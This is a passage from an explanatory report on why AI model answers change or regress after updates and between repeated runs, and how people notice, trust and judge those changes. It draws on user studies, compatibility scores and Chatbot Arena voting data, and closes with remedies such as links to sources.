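Sheng and Lu also sent the 10% of requests with the highest risk of regression back to the old version. For one Gemma update, this repaired 29% of the regressions on a programming test and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. For a Qwen update, it repaired 27% of the regressions on school maths problems but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, because doing so also undid some corrections. They chose these examples and signals after seeing the results, so the method might not work as well on a new update.

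Most of these signals require the probabilities or internal states of both versions, which commercial services rarely provide.

### What to do with two conflicting answers

Suppose someone asks an AI whether a clause in a lease lets the landlord end the lease early, and the answer changes from yes to no after an update. The following steps can help them tell whether the change is a correction or a regression, even if they can't judge the legal question.

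1. **Rerun both versions.** The user should send exactly the same text to each version about ten times, in a new conversation each time. If the old version is no longer available, rerunning the new one at least shows whether its answer is steady. A difference between versions can disappear on a second test. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes an advantage of Claude Opus 5 over Opus 4.8 that didn't hold when the researchers repeated their test about a day later.

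2. **Compare the frequencies.** If the old version says yes in nine of ten runs and the new one in two of ten, the difference is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.5%). If the counts are six and four, there is almost no evidence that anything changed (p = 66%), and the user shouldn't rely on either answer. If the old version was split and the new one always says no, the original yes was partly luck. The new version's steadiness is only weak evidence that it is right.

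3. **Check whether the facts or the reading of the question changed.** A newer model may know about a law that came into force after the old one's training, in which case both answers may have been right in their time. The versions may also have understood the question differently, for instance by assuming different countries or different meanings of "early". The user can ask each version which law, date and assumptions its answer depends on, then repeat the question with those details filled in. If the versions now agree, the original question was ambiguous.

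4. **Weigh the known gain in that domain.** An overall gain can be misleading. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy on Xu and Wu's knowledge questions rose by 3.8 points overall, but by 8.4 points on the easy ones and 0.1 on the hard ones. On the 57 medical questions, GPT-5.5 did 3.2 points worse than GPT-5.4 despite its overall gain. Newer versions can also be worse in general: *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.7 on a set of science problems, and in *AutoLab* (2026), a test of research and engineering tasks, Qwen 3.6 Plus did worse than Qwen 3.5 Plus. With a gain of 2 points on similar legal questions and 20% of the answers changed, the formula gives the new answer a 55% chance of being right. That is too little to justify signing or breaking a lease.

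5. **Seek outside evidence.** The user can ask both versions for something that is easier to check than the answer itself, such as the exact words of the clause, the section of the law or each step of a calculation. If the new version relies on a sentence that isn't in the lease, its answer has lost its support. An official source or a qualified person is better still. A model from another company can help, but different models often make the same mistakes. If no outside evidence is available, the safest course is to treat the question as open and choose the action that would do the least harm if either answer turned out to be wrong.

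An organisation that uses a model for thousands of requests can't do this for every changed answer. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend keeping an anchor set and measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes with each update, such as from answering to refusing or to authorising an action. They treat a change as a reason to inspect the request, not as a failure in itself. They also recommend scoring the answers for correctness, because the first measure misses cases in which the model still answers but says something different.

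## How people respond when AI answers vary or change

People tend to trust an answer more when they see it again and less when it changes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. Some participants said they grew more confident in an answer when ChatGPT repeated it and less confident when the answer changed. One asked whether Tesla's first car came out before or after Dropbox was founded, and ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed the change, asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer.

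People can reasonably lose confidence when an AI changes its answer to a question that has one right answer. They have much less reason to gain confidence when it repeats an answer, since a model can repeat its mistakes.

### Several answers side by side

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants guessed, then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant and answered three questions about them. Some passages named the United Kingdom, the right answer, and others named Germany. ChatGPT wrote the original passages, and the researchers edited them to match in length and structure.

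Participants who read conflicting passages thought the assistant was less capable. Their raw comprehension scores were about the same, but they did slightly better, by 0.13 standard deviations, once the analysis adjusted for how many of the passages were correct. This benefit appeared with two passages but not with three, perhaps because people reading three can go with the majority answer. One participant felt confident because "Germany came out twice".

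The study also counted how many people switched from their own guess to the answer most passages gave. When all three passages agreed, 11 of 12 people switched if that answer was right, and 8 of 9 switched if it was wrong. When one of the three passages disagreed, 27 of 38 (71%) switched if the majority answer was right, and 11 of 16 (69%) if it was wrong. These groups are small, but disagreement seems to have made people more likely to keep their own guess without making them better at spotting errors.

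A justified warning can still do harm if it makes people trust right and wrong answers alike less. In the finance test by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, about two thirds of the inconsistent answers were right. If a warning on such answers led people to reject 20 more in every 100 indiscriminately, they would reject about 13 right answers and 7 wrong ones. On a question with two options, they would end up worse off unless the warning also led them to check the answer somewhere else.

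### Contradictions within one answer

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult questions with two possible answers, each accompanied by a response from a fictional AI called Theta. Participants didn't know that half of the responses were wrong. Some responses included an explanation, and 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

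People agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers that came with a consistent explanation. They agreed with 69.7% of those with a contradictory explanation, even though they could have refuted these answers from the text itself. With no explanation, they agreed with about 73% of the wrong answers, so the contradictions did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of having an explanation.

The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random. All of them concerned three questions, whose wrong answers may have been less tempting anyway. None of the right answers came with a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also put people off right answers.

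*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), an experiment, also found that people relied less on inconsistent responses. The effect was stronger among participants who had first watched a video presenting language models as machines.

### Updates that break what users have learned

People who work with an AI system for a long time can learn where it fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. If she still trusts it on those patients, she may make worse decisions about them than she did with the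 old version.

To test this, the researchers built a game in which online workers sorted 150 objects into defective and not defective with an AI partner called Marvin. Players who accepted Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. They could instead have the computer work out the answer for no reward. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, players had to learn when Marvin was wrong, for instance on blue squares.

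Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, Marvin now failed only on a subset of the objects it had got wrong before, such as small blue squares, and their earnings rose. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had got right before. Those players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn where it failed.

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

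C = (items both versions get right) / (items the old version got right)

Suppose the old version gets 80 of 100 items right and the new one gets 85. If the new version gets all of those 80 right, the score C is 1. If it gets 10 of them wrong but 15 others right, its accuracy is still 85%, but C is 70/80, or 0.875. C falls with every negative flip, which is a right answer that an update turns wrong. It counts all of these flips equally, but only those in areas where the user trusts the system are likely to mislead anyone. If a doctor double-checks every prediction about children, new errors in those predictions will take up her time but won't mislead her.

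Ordinary retraining can produce low compatibility scores. The researchers trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the old model in each pair and 5,000 for the new one. The new model performed better in all six comparisons, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

For language models, the evidence comes from benchmarks. When Echterhoff and colleagues compared Llama 1 with Llama 2 on a multiple-choice test, 10.3% of the answers went from right to wrong. The old model was right about 73% of the time, so the compatibility was about 0.86. They also found more negative flips where the gain in accuracy was smaller. Nobody seems to have repeated the team experiment with a language model, and the result may not carry over directly because Marvin's partners saw their earnings change after every decision. Someone who can't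 check a chatbot's answers gets no such feedback and may never learn where it fails, before or after an update.

### Whether users notice silent changes

In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) tested whether people can tell when the model behind a tool has changed. Their 252 participants searched for matches to portraits from the American Civil War, using a face recognition system that switched at random between a 2017 model and a 2021 model. After each of eight searches, participants rated the system's accuracy. From the second search on, they also judged whether the model was the same as before.

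Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of the cases where it hadn't. The old model returned an average of 378 results per search and the new one 20, and participants could see the number of results while they compared. But their judgments followed their impressions of accuracy rather than the number of results or the waiting time.

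Most searches used a new portrait, so the results would have looked different even with the same model. Chatbot users who ask a new question each time are in the same position. Participants rated the new model as more accurate, at 34 against 18 on a scale from −100 to 100, but could not tell that the model had changed. They gained little from the improvement, finding 63% of the true matches in the results with the new model and 56% with the old. About 81% of the matches they chose were correct with either model.

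The experiment provides little evidence of how well people notice changes in a chatbot's tone or style, which may be more obvious than changes in search results.

### Complaints and rising standards

Complaints that a chatbot has become worse can come from a change in its users. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for such a change in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and compare answers from two models. Visitors can vote that one answer is better, that the two are tied or that both are bad, and they see the models' names only after voting. The researchers analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were dated snapshots or had fixed, published weights.

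Voters became harder to satisfy over time. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all fourteen pairs that had received many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But when voters did prefer one answer, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the start.

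A stable ranking doesn't rule out a decline that hit all the models equally, so the researchers also tested other explanations:

- **Changed models.** The rise was at least as large for models with published weights (2.12 points a month) as for the dated snapshots of OpenAI and Anthropic (1.41 points).
- **Harder prompts.** Allowing for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts reduced the rise only to 1.63 points. On easy English prompts it was 1.30.
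- **Different voters.** The same voters became harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote the later they arrived.

The models on the voting site improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Better models had most likely raised people's expectations, though voters may also have learned to look more closely for errors. The voting records contain no prompt texts, so prompts may also have become harder in ways the labels don't capture. The records identify voters by internet address, which several people can share.

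A provider that doesn't change a model can therefore expect the model's ratings to fall. To correct for this, Chen, Zheng and Zhu used votes on other models to estimate how much stricter voters became each month, then subtracted that change. This reduced the average apparent decline of 18 models from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

Complaints can still be right, and those about Claude Code in spring 2026 had real causes. GPT-4's behaviour did change in 2023, though the measurements did not show the general decline that many users perceived. Many complaints at once are a good reason to test a model, but they don't show what has changed.

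### Luck, long conversations and prompts

Answers can seem to get worse even when neither the model nor the user has changed, partly by chance. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that repeated runs in chat interfaces agreed 94.8% of the time. At that rate, someone who repeats 20 questions has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one changed answer, even if the model has not been updated.

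*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that accuracy fell within the first 20 turns of a conversation, even though the tasks got no harder. Replies became more alike as accuracy fell, so a user who took consistency as a sign of quality would have missed the decline. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier turns that cause it.

Prompts can also stop working because they leave a requirement unstated. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared how successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 met stated and unstated requirements. After an update, models were almost twice as likely to get much worse at an unstated requirement as at a stated one. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt didn't include this requirement. The model had changed in such cases, but the user could probably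 restore the old behaviour by asking for it.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found, in an experiment with 240 people, that participants carried their opinion of an AI's accuracy into new tasks. A belief 10 points higher after one task predicted a starting belief 3 points higher in the next. The AI's actual accuracy mattered only to the extent that it had shaped their opinion. A few bad answers could therefore make someone expect the AI to fail at unrelated tasks.

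A user can separate these causes by rerunning a saved prompt in new conversations, shuffling the new answers with saved old ones, hiding the dates and judging which are better. The Arena votes suggest that people's choices between two answers change less than their judgments of whether an answer is good enough.

### Which remedies help

Designers have tried several ways to help users decide when to trust an answer. A useful method should lead people to reject more wrong answers without also rejecting as many right ones.

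**Agreement displays.** *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied an AI that judged prices from a picture and a list of attributes. Some participants could see whether the two assessments agreed. They followed the advice more often when the assessments agreed, but seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions, even though it was a useful sign of error. This may be because the display didn't explain what disagreement meant. The study tested two parts of one system, not repeated runs of a chatbot, so a score such as "9 of 10 runs agree" might have a different effect.

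Such a score would also need a program to determine which answers count as the same. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (2025) compared automatic measures of consistency with users' ratings and found that none matched.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's real accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. People still couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when both had the same score. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Those who saw the AI's probabilities got 47.0% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its prediction and 60% for the AI alone. Participants who read a written explanation from a language model got 72.5% right, perhaps because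 an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument.

**Sources.** Explanations had a worse effect on the factual questions in the study by Kim and colleagues, where people couldn't check them as easily. Links to sources worked better. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two, because half of Theta's answers were right.

| Theta's response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
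|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and cut agreement with wrong ones by ten points. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with right answers further, but agreement with wrong ones was almost as high as with the answer only. The gain from sources was limited because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, versus 24.2% for those who didn't, though those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The study's links were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of sources a chatbot supplies.

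Making people more sceptical of an AI may not change how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches each claim in an AI's answer about research papers with the supporting evidence. The 26 participants trusted the AI less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on it did not change significantly.

**Version notices.** Mohanty and colleagues followed their experiment with a two-week diary study of ten regular users of a Civil War photo website. The site told them that a new model was available, without describing it, and let them switch between the two. The users preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. Their theories about how the models differed often conflicted. One thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time, and another guessed that the new one could read writing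 on the photos. The study didn't measure whether the notice led to more correct identifications.

In the earlier experiment, people who believed that the model had changed scrolled through about two more results but didn't compare more photos or take more time. Simply telling people that a model is new therefore seems unlikely to make them check its answers more carefully. The doctor in the hospital example would need to know that the new version makes its errors on elderly patients.
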